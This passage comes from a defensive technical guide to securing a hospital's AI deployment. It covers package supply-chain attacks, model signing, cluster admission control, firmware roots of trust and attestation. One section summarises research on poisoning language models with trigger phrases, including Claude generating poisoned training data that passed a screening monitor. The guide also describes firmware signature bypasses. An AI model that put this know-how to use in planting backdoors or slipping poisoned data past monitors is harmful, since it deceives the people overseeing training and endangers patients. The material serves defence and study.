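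Comparing the package with the public source code would have worked better. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found an extra line in the released configuration that copied a hidden folder into the installed package. Neither the line nor the folder appeared in any public version of the code. The release's version tag also pointed to code labelled 1.108.0 instead of 1.107.0. Mozilla.ai's article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* draws the same lesson from the March attack, in which the source code was also clean.

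This comparison is easy for plain Python files. Compiled code is harder, because two builds of the same source can differ in harmless ways, such as embedded dates. The developers have to make their builds reproducible, so that the same source always produces identical bytes. The comparison also cannot detect a backdoor in the public source itself.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials extends the hospital's software inventory to the components inside each program, usually with their hashes. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The list would have helped the hospital after either LiteLLM attack, though it would not have stopped the attack itself. LiteLLM warned that people could have received the package indirectly, for example through a framework for building agents, so the hospital could have been running it without choosing it. With a bill of materials for each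 of its images, the hospital could have searched them all for the package within minutes.

An inventory of production images still does not include packages installed only in temporary jobs. If a test job installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, ran for five minutes and deleted its container, the malware would have had time to steal the job's credentials, but no production image would contain the package. Datadog advises that if a machine or build job installed a malicious version, all its credentials should be treated as stolen. To find those jobs, the hospital needs to keep its build logs as well as its bills of materials.

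An AI bill of materials adds the model's name and version, its base model, its training data sets and its licence. Users can check a hash against the file they received, but they cannot confirm a list of training data from the weights. The document is more dependable for models that the hospital trains itself. If the hospital records the hash of the base model, each data set and the training code, it can later identify every model trained on a tampered data set.

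### Signing models and choosing safe file formats

A large model usually arrives as many weight files, together with configuration files and the vocabulary used to turn text into numbers. OpenSSF's model-signing project treats them as a single unit. Its tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The recipient repeats the hashing and compares the results, so the check fails if any file has been altered, removed or added. The publisher can sign with Sigstore or with an ordinary key.

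Hashing the hospital's 140 GB model at 1 GB per second would take about 140 seconds, which is tolerable when a server starts. If the model's publisher does not sign its releases, the hospital can still record the hashes of the copy it tested and sign them itself. This protects against later changes to the model, but not against changes made before the download.

The file format matters too, because files in some formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that connects to an attacker's server. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has restricted by default what a file can call during loading. Earlier versions offered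 this restriction as an option, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even with the option on.

The safetensors format, from the AI company Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A short header at the start of the file gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The format provides no way to call a function, although an attacker could still exploit a flaw in the program that reads the file.

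A model download can contain executable code even when the weights are in safetensors format. Some models come with their own Python files, which Hugging Face's software runs if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. The hospital should keep that option off, accept only safetensors, and convert any weights in an older format on an isolated machine that has no credentials.

### Rejecting unsigned images at the cluster

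Admission control is the check that a cluster makes before it accepts a new workload or a changed configuration. Kubernetes does not verify image signatures by default, so an administrator has to add a policy program such as Kyverno or Sigstore's policy controller. When someone asks to start a pod, the check runs as follows:

1. The API server confirms who is making the request and whether they may create pods, then passes the request to the policy program.
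2. The policy program looks up the image's tag and replaces it with the digest, so that moving the tag later has no effect.
3. It fetches the signature and provenance for that digest and compares the signer with a list of approved identities.
4. If the check succeeds, the API server accepts the pod, and a node downloads the image with that exact digest. Otherwise the API server returns an error.

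The hospital can approve only the identity of its own build pipeline. It buys the letter-scanning tool as a finished image, so it can verify the supplier's signature once, scan the image, copy it to its own registry and add its own signature. If the tool runs outside the cluster, as recommended earlier, the script that starts its virtual machine has to make the same check.

The administrator has to decide what happens when the policy program is down. If the API server then accepts pods unchecked, an attacker who can crash the policy program can run anything. If it refuses them, the cluster can't replace crashed pods, possibly including those of the policy program itself. Administrators usually choose refusal and exempt a few system areas of the cluster, so anyone who can create pods there can avoid the check. An intruder with administrator's rights on a node can also bypass the API server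 by putting a pod description in a certain folder, because the node's kubelet starts any pod described there.

Image checks also miss anything that a container downloads after it starts. Model servers commonly fetch their weights from separate storage, so a correctly signed image can load altered weights. The hospital can add a small start-up container that verifies the model's signature and stops the pod if the check fails.

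None of this would have helped against the March attack if the hospital's own pipeline had installed LiteLLM without a lock file. The pipeline would have built the malicious package into a signed image, which the cluster would have accepted. Admission control relies on the pipeline's checks, so weak checks there weaken it too. It also checks an image only once, at admission, so it must be combined with checks on what is already running.

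### How a backdoor gets into model weights

A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to find than malicious code in a package, which an expert can read, because the backdoor is spread over billions of numbers. Whoever trains the model can also introduce a backdoor unknowingly, by using data that an attacker has poisoned.

Researchers once assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of its training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned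 document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a few hundred random words or word fragments. The attack succeeded if a model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (trained it further on a smaller data set) to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

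The figure of 250 applies to a simple backdoor that only makes the model produce nonsense. A subtler backdoor, such as one that omits drug allergies from a summary, may need more examples. The hospital's model also has 70 billion parameters, over five times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Still, the result shows that a huge data set is not protected by its size alone. An outsider can publish 250 web pages in an afternoon, and a contractor who prepares the hospital's training examples could add that many even more easily.

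Further training on clean data offers some protection against backdoors, but not reliably. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Mixing clean data with poisoned data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German, along with a trigger. The model never answered in German when they trained it only on those lists. The backdoor appeared when they added clean examples of the same kind, and it grew stronger as they added more.

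A possible explanation, according to Clarke and colleagues, is that when every example of a task contains both the trigger and the hidden trait, the model tends to associate the trait with the task rather than with the trigger. Adding clean examples of the same task, which contain neither, would make the trigger the best available predictor of the trait. For a data set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when clean and poisoned examples were mixed, and almost absent when the data was all clean or all poisoned. An organisation that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong, add the batch to its main data set and create the backdoor.

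### Finding backdoors in data and models

One defence is to screen training data before use. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* by having Claude write training data that would make a small research model behave badly in general, without any trigger. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since a real attacker would rarely have the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, the result means that a data set that passes screening can produce a harmful model.

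Screening also has to happen before training, so the hospital could not do it for the public model, which it had no part in training. It could test the finished model with many prompts, but it would have to guess the trigger. If the trigger were three tokens (the word fragments that models read) from a vocabulary of 128,000, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 66 years.

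Some newer methods look inside the model to narrow the search. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight models, which relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for possible triggers among them, and checks whether each one has an unusual effect on the model's internal activity and output. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so a clean result would be weak evidence against a backdoor that drops a different allergy from each patient's summary.

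Access also makes a large difference to human investigators. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams that could study the weights and training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The hospital has the public model's weights but not its training data, so its level of access is between those of the two groups.

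The hospital does have the training data for its own fine-tuned models, so it could try to trace bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates one way to do this using gradients, the small changes that an example would make to a model's weights during training. The method compares the gradients of the training examples with those of the model's harmful outputs to try to identify the examples responsible. An investigator needs a harmful output to start from, so this kind of tracing is more useful after an incident than before one.

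No current method can certify that a large model is free of backdoors. The hospital can reduce the risk by choosing a publisher with a reputation to lose and by controlling who can add to its fine-tuning data. It can also limit the damage from a backdoor. For example, ordinary software could copy each patient's allergy list directly from the records into the summary, so that no trigger in a doctor's note could make the model leave it out.

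## Starting servers from a hardware root of trust

The hospital's cluster can check the signature on every image, but altered server firmware could falsify the result. The servers therefore need to start from code that an intruder can't change and extend trust from there one stage at a time. The provider owns the hardware and does most of this work, but the hospital can check some of the results.

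### The start-up chain

A server loads its software in stages, and each stage prepares the machine for the next. On a typical server the order is as follows:

1. A small processor runs the boot ROM, a program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon and nobody can update. On AMD's server chips this is the Secure Processor, an ARM core that starts before the main cores, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*.
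2. The boot ROM reads the first changeable firmware from a flash chip and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. The public key, or a hash of it, sits in fuses that the factory can burn only once.
3. That firmware checks the main firmware, usually a version of UEFI, the standard that replaced the old BIOS.
4. UEFI finds the boot loader, on a disk or over the network, and compares it with a list of approved keys and a list of revoked ones.
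5. The boot loader checks the operating system's kernel and starts it. The kernel can then check its own drivers.

This procedure is called secure boot. If a signature check fails at any stage, the machine does not run the next stage. The UEFI feature named Secure Boot covers only steps 4 and 5, so a server with it enabled can still start from altered main firmware if nothing enforces the earlier steps.

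Measured boot follows the same path. Each stage hashes the next component and records the hash in a protected register, but runs the component regardless of the hash.

Suppose an attacker replaces the kernel on one of the 20 servers with an older version that has a known flaw but carries a valid signature. Secure boot accepts it unless that version is on the revoked list. Measured boot also lets it run, but records a hash that differs from the approved one. If the attacker installs an unsigned kernel instead, secure boot stops the machine without outside help. Measured boot alone would let the kernel run, and it protects nothing until another party reads the recorded values and acts on them, for example by withholding a key. Operators therefore usually want both.

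### How the register records the chain

The register holds a single value, which starts at zero when the machine is switched on. Software cannot write a value of its choice into it. It can only submit a component's hash, and the chip then updates the register by this rule:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is a cryptographic hash function, commonly SHA-256, and || means that the two values are joined end to end.

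This example applies the rule to small numbers. Let H be the remainder after dividing by 97, written with two digits. Suppose the firmware, boot loader and kernel have the hashes 12, 45 and 78. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 12 gives 0012, which leaves a remainder of 12. Joining 12 and 45 gives 1245, which leaves 81. Joining 81 and 78 gives 8178, which leaves 30, the final value of the register.

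| Start-up | Hashes in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 12, 45, 78 | 12, 81, 30 |
| Altered boot loader | 12, 46, 78 | 12, 82, 33 |
| Same components, first two swapped | 45, 12, 78 | 45, 50, 34 |

Order matters because each result feeds into the next calculation. This is useful because a machine that loads its security settings before a driver may behave differently from one that loads them afterwards.

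The altered boot loader can't erase its own record, because the firmware submitted the hash 46 before the boot loader ran. But it controls the next step, so it can submit a false hash for the kernel. In the toy version, submitting 75 would work, since 8275 leaves a remainder of 30, the approved value. With SHA-256, it would have to find such a number by trial, which would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. Restarting the machine would clear the register, but the firmware would then record the altered boot loader again.

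The final value doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of every hash in order. A checker repeats the calculation from the log. If an attacker has edited the log, the result won't match the value in the register.

The code that takes the first measurement has to be immutable, because an attacker who controlled it could record the approved hash for every later component and run different code instead.

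### The devices that hold the root

The traditional device is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the main board or a function inside the processor. A TPM usually has 24 registers, so the firmware, boot loader and settings can be recorded separately. It also holds private keys that never leave it, and uses one to sign the register values. It can encrypt a secret and later decrypt it only if the registers hold particular values. The TPM only records the hashes that the firmware sends, and doesn't inspect the machine itself.

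Disks, network cards and other parts run firmware too, and many are too small or cheap for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the same industry group as the TPM, gives them an identity that depends on their firmware. The factory puts a random secret into each device, which only the first code can read. That code combines the secret with the hash of the next layer to derive a new secret, then blocks access to the original until the next restart. Every later layer repeats the step:

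next secret = KDF(current secret, H(next layer))

KDF is a key derivation function, which produces the same output from the same inputs but can't be run backwards. Each layer uses its secret to create a key pair, and the previous layer signs a certificate for the public key. An altered second layer receives a different secret, so it can't produce the signatures of the approved version. It also can't recover the first layer's secret, as long as the first layer erased that secret in time. However, a legitimate update also changes the keys, so the owner has to recognise the new ones.

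Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and other large chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022. It contains its own small processor, boot ROM and cryptographic circuits, and uses DICE to derive its identity. Caliptra checks and measures its own firmware first, then records measurements for the rest of the chip. Outsiders can check the published circuit design and code for flaws, which they can't do with a proprietary block. They still have to trust the manufacturer to build the chip from that design.

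The GPU needs its own root of trust because it runs firmware that the main processor's start-up chain doesn't cover. NVIDIA's H100 has one on the chip. It checks the GPU's firmware at start-up, records measurements and signs them with a key unique to that GPU. NVIDIA issues the certificate that lets others recognise the key. A server with eight GPUs therefore has at least nine roots of trust, counting only one for the processor. An approved value from one doesn't verify the components covered by the others.

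The components of a server use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to authenticate to one another. In the hospital's server, the GPU driver inside the confidential virtual machine first agrees on a protocol version and algorithms with the GPU. It then fetches the GPU's certificates and checks that they chain back to NVIDIA. Next, it sends a random number, which the GPU signs together with its measurements, so an attacker can't replay an old response containing a different number. The two sides then agree on keys to encrypt their traffic. SPDM can establish that the GPU is genuine, but its firmware may still have a known flaw, so somebody has to compare the measurements with approved ones.

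### Protecting, checking and restoring firmware

A server that does not start after an attack keeps the attacker's code from running, but it also can't serve patients. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) therefore sets three goals for firmware and the settings it depends on.

**Protection** means that only an authenticated update can change the firmware. The device has to check the update's signature itself, and there must be no way to write to the flash chip that bypasses this check. **Detection** means finding unauthorised changes, preferably before the altered code runs. **Recovery** means restoring a known-good version from a place the attacker couldn't reach.

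When the power comes on, a separate security chip can hold the management controller in reset and check the signature on the controller's flash memory. If the check fails, the chip restores a protected copy and checks again. While the server runs, the chip monitors the connection to the flash memory and blocks any write that isn't part of an approved update.

If the protected copy of the firmware dates from the server's delivery, restoring it brings back every flaw that later updates fixed. An attacker could then damage the current firmware on purpose to force the server back to the old version. The operator has to update the protected copy too, and the device should reject firmware versions below a set minimum.

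### The management controller as the weak point

The management controller is an attractive target because of its power over the server. It is often vulnerable because it offers a web page and several older remote-control services on a network, and operators update it less often than an operating system.

CVE-2024-54085 was a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0. The flaw was in the controller's interface for requests from its own server. Attackers could skip authentication by forging a network request that seemed to come from the server itself. The controller trusted the request because of its apparent origin, which zero trust is supposed to prevent.

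The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists MegaRAC SPx versions 12.x before 12.7 and 13.x before 13.5 as affected. On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first management-controller flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. US federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. AMI's fix didn't protect a server until the server's maker had added it to its own firmware and the operator had installed that firmware.

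Flaws in Supermicro's controllers showed how an intruder who already had administrator rights could keep their access. Before it installs new firmware, a Supermicro controller reads a table that lists the regions of the file covered by the signature. It hashes those regions and checks the result against the signature. Because the table came from the uploaded file, an attacker could move the genuine code to an unused part of the file, put malicious code in its old place, and alter the table to point to the moved copy. The controller would then hash the genuine code, find a valid signature and install the malicious code.

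NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, which Supermicro patched by January 2025. In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025), a researcher at the firmware security company Binarly, showed that the patch was incomplete. Supermicro had restricted where the table could place each region, but the controller still used the first table it found. Ivanov inserted his own table ahead of the genuine one and replaced the controller's boot loader on an X12STW-F board. The bypass became CVE-2025-7937.

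He found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, on the X13SEM-F, a board that Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust for its controller. He changed 512 bytes of the controller's kernel, and the board accepted the file and ran the altered kernel. The root of trust didn't stop it because, at start-up, it checked only the boot loader and not the kernel that runs next.

The Hacker News (2025) reported medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for these two flaws. The scores are moderate partly because the attacker first needs administrator access to the controller. This requirement offers less protection on rented hardware, where a dishonest technician might have that access. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* adds that an attacker could trick an honest administrator into installing the file. The malicious firmware would then give access to the server's operating system,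 and it would remain after restarts and after the server's disks were wiped for the next customer.

Supermicro's next fixes failed too. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that the new code required the table to include a region at a fixed position. Ivanov met this requirement with a one-byte region and kept control of the rest of the table. On the X12STW-F, Supermicro had also removed the restrictions it added the first time.

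| Board | Flaw disclosed in September 2025 | First fix | Flaw in that fix | Working fix, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X12STW-F | CVE-2025-7937 | 01.07.09 | CVE-2025-12006 | 01.08.08 |
| X13SEM-F | CVE-2025-6198 | 01.05.02 | CVE-2025-12007 | 01.06.10 |

Ivanov examined the January versions and confirmed that they block these attacks and attempts to reinstall older firmware. But he noted that Supermicro was still signing with the same keys, so the signatures on the old, vulnerable versions remained valid and only the other checks blocked them. He also noted that on the X13SEM-F, the new check ran in the controller's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment where the old check ran, so an attacker with full control of the controller might be able to bypass the new check.

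The January firmware versions are no longer enough. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* reports that in July 2026 Supermicro announced another controller flaw, CVE-2026-3821, which lets a logged-in attacker run arbitrary code and also requires a firmware update.

Other makers have similar problems. In August 2026 the network-scanning company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei, Supermicro and others. It also found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, as TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports that in September runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, including one that let attackers bypass authentication.

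An operator should therefore assume that a controller will have another serious flaw. The operator can put all controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators' machines can reach, and block the path from each server to its own controller where the hardware allows. It should also install updates promptly and reinstall the controller's firmware between customers.

### What a tenant can check

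The hospital can't do any of this, because the provider runs the controllers. What it can verify depends on what it rents:

| What the hospital wants to check | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine | Whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own firmware and kernel | Only through a virtual TPM that the provider runs | Yes, starting from a report that the processor signs | Yes, if the provider gives access to the TPM |
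| The host's firmware and hypervisor | No | Only the version of the processor's security firmware | The firmware, as far as the TPM records it; there is normally no provider's hypervisor |
| The GPU's firmware | Usually not | Yes, from a report that the GPU signs | Yes, if the GPU's mode and driver support it |
| The management controller's firmware | No | No | Rarely |

A virtual TPM is a program that imitates the chip. For an ordinary virtual machine, it runs on the provider's host, so a dishonest provider could make it report anything. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor measures the machine's initial memory, which usually includes its firmware but not everything on its disk. The firmware has to continue the chain by checking or measuring the kernel, preferably with a virtual TPM that runs inside the protected memory.

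The confidential machine also makes the gaps in the table less serious, because even an intruder who takes over the management controller shouldn't be able to read the patient records in the machine's encrypted memory. But Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's design assumes the provider won't physically attack the running hardware. The hospital therefore still trusts the provider with physical access to the server, even though it doesn't trust the provider's hypervisor.

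The hospital has to rely on its contract for the rest. It can ask which controllers the servers use, which firmware versions they run, how quickly the provider installs fixes, and whether the controllers share a network with customers' machines. The answers are promises that an auditor can spot-check but the hospital can't verify from inside its virtual machines.

### What a root of trust cannot show

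One limit is that even approved firmware can contain design flaws. EDK II, the open-source code behind most makers' UEFI firmware, had a flaw in its network-boot driver for 18 years. TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, published an advisory on the flaw (CVE-2026-97631) in October 2026 and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers can exploit while a server starts over the network. An attacker who can reach the server sends oversized error messages, which overflow a fixed area of memory and reliably crash the server. An attacker who knows the exact firmware build can also run code. Google's researchers used the flaw to switch off the firmware's signature checks in memory, and the machine started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was still on.

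Measured boot might not have exposed the attack. The firmware on the flash chip was genuine, so its hash would have been correct. Once running inside that firmware, the attacker's code could in principle have recorded the approved kernel's hash and started a different kernel. The register would still have identified the vulnerable firmware, so a checker could have refused every machine with that version, but doing so immediately would have excluded many uncompromised servers. A fix exists, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that it could take months to reach deployed machines.

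The flaw matters to cloud providers because they often use network boot to reinstall servers in bulk. Until the new firmware arrives, a provider can turn network boot off or confine it to an isolated network. Virtual machines often use firmware built from EDK II too, but the hospital's virtual machines start from disk images and don't need network boot. They may still be exposed to another EDK II flaw, listed in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2296 (GCVE-0-2025-2296)* (2025), which lets an unverified kernel bypass Secure Boot in direct boot mode, where the hypervisor passes a kernel directly to the virtual machine.

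The root of trust can itself have flaws. Asad and colleagues note that researchers have extracted the secret used to derive the signing keys from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which made it possible to forge attestation reports from those chips.

Malicious firmware with a correct signature is harder to deal with. If someone steals a manufacturer's signing key, or an employee adds a backdoor to an official update, secure boot accepts the result, just as PyPI's users accepted the signed LiteLLM release in October. Measured boot records a new hash, but the hospital expects one after an update and would probably approve it. Attackers may not need to steal the signing key if the manufacturer has set the server to trust the wrong key. Ivanov reported in 2025 that the X13SEM-F still checked parts of its controller's firmware during start-up with test keys, which developers tend to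 guard less carefully than the keys for finished products.

The start-up record also doesn't cover what happens after start-up. If an intruder exploits the kernel of a hospital node on its ninetieth day running, the registers still hold the values from day one. Linux can extend the record by hashing each program file before running it. This would reveal a new malicious program on the disk, but not code injected into a program already in memory. Restarting the nodes on a schedule removes that kind of malware and produces fresh measurements, but the intruder can come back the same way unless somebody has fixed the flaw.

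## Releasing keys and model weights only to verified machines

Whoever checks a server's start-up record can enforce the result by withholding a key the server needs. A key broker is a service that releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model, only after attestation succeeds. Using a key broker, the hospital can keep an encrypted model in the provider's storage and send the key only to a machine it has checked. A thief who copies the stored model can't use it without the key.

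### The roles in remote attestation

Vendors use different names for the parts of this process. *RFC 9334*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, defines a common vocabulary. The attester is the machine that has to prove its condition. It produces evidence, which is a signed set of measurements. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues a result. The relying party uses that result to decide, for example, whether to release a key. In one of the RFC's examples, a manufacturer gives a device the key to a machine-learning model only after the device passes verification.

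When the hospital checks one of its 20 servers, the confidential virtual machine is the attester and the hospital's key broker is the relying party. The chip makers vouch for the keys that sign the evidence. The hospital should run the verifier itself or choose one independent of the provider, because a provider that controls the verifier could make it approve any machine.

A GPU server is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device. One component collects evidence for the verifier from all of the server's roots of trust. If one GPU is not in confidential mode, the server should fail verification, even if the processor's report shows no problems.

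Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the attester gets a result directly from the verifier and then presents it to any relying party that accepts it. The passport model saves work when a machine needs several secrets, but the machine's condition may have changed since the verifier issued the result.

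### Fresh evidence from the right machine

A dishonest technician could record valid evidence from an approved server, change the server's software and then present the recording. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways to prevent this:

- **Nonces.** The checking side sends a random number for the attester to sign, as the GPU driver does with the GPU.
- **Synchronised clocks.** The attester includes the time. This is awkward in a virtual machine if the hypervisor can influence its clock.
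- **Epoch IDs.** A server sends every machine a new value at regular intervals, so evidence that contains the current value can't be older than the interval.

If the relying party and the verifier are separate services, the design has to specify which one checks the nonce. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) describes two arrangements. The relying party can create the nonce and pass it to the verifier, or the verifier can copy the nonce from the evidence into its result and leave the comparison to the relying party. If each service is built to rely on the other for the check, replayed evidence will pass.

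An altered server could still obtain the secret by forwarding the broker's nonce to a genuine server and presenting that server's fresh evidence as its own. To prevent this, the attester creates a key pair in its protected memory and includes a hash of the public key in its evidence. The broker then encrypts the secret with that public key, so only the machine that produced the evidence can decrypt it.

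### NVIDIA's seven steps

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that uses Kata Containers to run each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential virtual machine. Its companion project Trustee provides both the verifier and the key broker, as Red Hat (2026) explains. NVIDIA describes the release of a model's key in seven steps:

1. A program in the pod needs the key. An attestation agent in the same virtual machine contacts the key broker.
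2. The agent collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the broker.
3. The broker forwards them to the attestation service, which acts as the verifier.
4. The attestation service checks the reports against its policy and against reference values from a separate service. It can pass some of this work to services that NVIDIA and Intel run for their own chips.
5. If the checks succeed, the broker returns a token and a session ID to the agent.
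6. The agent presents the token and asks for the particular key. The broker fetches the key from its store and sends it to a component of the virtual machine called the Confidential Data Hub.
7. The hub gives the key to the model's container, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The first four steps follow the background-check model, and the token then works like a passport.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for the GPU, the verifier has to check the signature and certificates and ask NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's approved measurements for those versions and compares every value. NVIDIA supplies these reference values, but the hospital has to supply those for its own virtual machine image. According to NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide,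 the attestation agent also switches the GPU to its "Ready" state during this process.

Pods depend on the broker for more than model keys. NVIDIA's *Attestation* page lists encrypted container images, registries that require a login and sealed secrets among the features that need attestation. If the only broker fails, no pod that uses these features can start, so the hospital needs at least two.

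The host needs preparation as well. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* specify Ubuntu 25.10 on the host, a patched version of the QEMU hypervisor and Kubernetes 1.32 or later. The hospital can't install a hypervisor on hardware that the provider administers, so it has to ask whether the provider supports this setup.

### The hospital's 140 GB model

Suppose the hospital has trained the model further on patient records. The release team encrypts the new version, also 140 GB, with a 256-bit key and uploads it to the provider's storage. The team keeps the key in a broker in the hospital's own building. The broker's policy names the approved virtual machine image, the oldest acceptable processor firmware and the model server's container image, and requires every GPU to be in confidential mode.

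Attestation adds little to start-up time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a processor and an H200 GPU. They used a pre-production server and had to skip part of Intel's signature check and some of the GPU's measurements, so a full check may take longer.

Moving the weights takes more time. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one processor core can encrypt or decrypt about 13.9 GB per second, so decrypting the model would take about 10 seconds. The link to the GPU carried 10 GB per second in one of their confidential tests and 3.5 GB in another, compared with 51.6 GB without protection. At those rates, copying the model to one GPU takes between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about 3. The hospital has this delay only when a server starts.

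Even with the public model, the hospital has to protect the prompts. It can have the broker release the private key for the model server's TLS certificate only to a verified machine. The agent checks the certificate when it connects, so an unverified machine can't pose as the model server, and the encrypted connection ends inside protected memory.

The sender can also check the server directly. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and records their measurements in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it. Apple therefore can't secretly send one person's requests to servers with special software, but someone still has to study the published images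 to find a backdoor. Meta described a similar system for WhatsApp's AI features in 2025.

### The gap between a virtual machine and a pod

The start-up measurement of a confidential virtual machine doesn't cover the container image, which the machine downloads later. Evidence from one of the hospital's nodes can show that an approved operating system is running on genuine hardware, but not which containers are running.

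Suppose an intruder gains administrator rights on the Kubernetes API server and starts a pod on that node. The pod runs inside the confidential virtual machine and the node's evidence remains valid, so a broker that checks only the node will give the intruder's pod the key.

An intruder may not need a new pod. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use "kubectl exec" to open a session in a container already running inside the protected machine. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore measures the application itself and releases keys to it only after this second check, which adds about 0.015 seconds. It also turns off memory dumps in the virtual machine's kernel. This should stop an administrator with ordinary tools, but not one who took over the kernel, because the version they tested doesn't encrypt the application's memory separately.

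### C8s: clusters with an untrusted control plane

In the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the provider runs the control plane and the customer can't attest it. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, describe a system for such clusters from their company, Confidential.ai. They treat the control plane, the hypervisor, the storage and the service's own operators as hostile. They trust the chip makers and the measured code, and they trust whoever houses the servers not to attack the hardware physically. They concede that this "is not zero trust".

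The Certificate Distribution Service runs in its own confidential virtual machine and acts as verifier, certificate authority and key broker. The operator checks its attestation evidence by hand once, at installation, and the service then checks everything else. A pod receives a certificate only after it passes attestation, and other pods refuse connections without one. Certificates last for hours, and a pod has to pass attestation again to renew it. If the operator withdraws approval of an image, pods running it lose access when their certificates expire.

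By default, C8s gives each pod its own confidential virtual machine. To cover the container image, the operator can put a list of permitted images into the configuration that the processor measures. An agent inside the pod then refuses any other image. This gives the strongest proof, but every change to the list changes the measurement. The operator can instead put the customer's public signing key into the configuration, which lets the customer approve new images by signing them, without changing the measurement.

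C8s can also protect a whole node. In this arrangement, a plug-in compares each new container with a signed list and blocks the intruder's pod, regardless of the API server's instructions. The plug-in acts only when a container starts, so it wouldn't stop "kubectl exec", which runs a program in an existing container. Asad and colleagues don't include that command in their list of attacks from a compromised control plane.

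Before C8s releases a model key, it checks the virtual machine, the container image and a rule for that key. In the recommended mode, the key's owner then checks the evidence independently and encrypts the key for that one pod. The broker passes on only ciphertext, so an attacker who controls the broker doesn't get the key. This would suit the owner of the licensed medical model, who has reason to distrust both the hospital and the provider.

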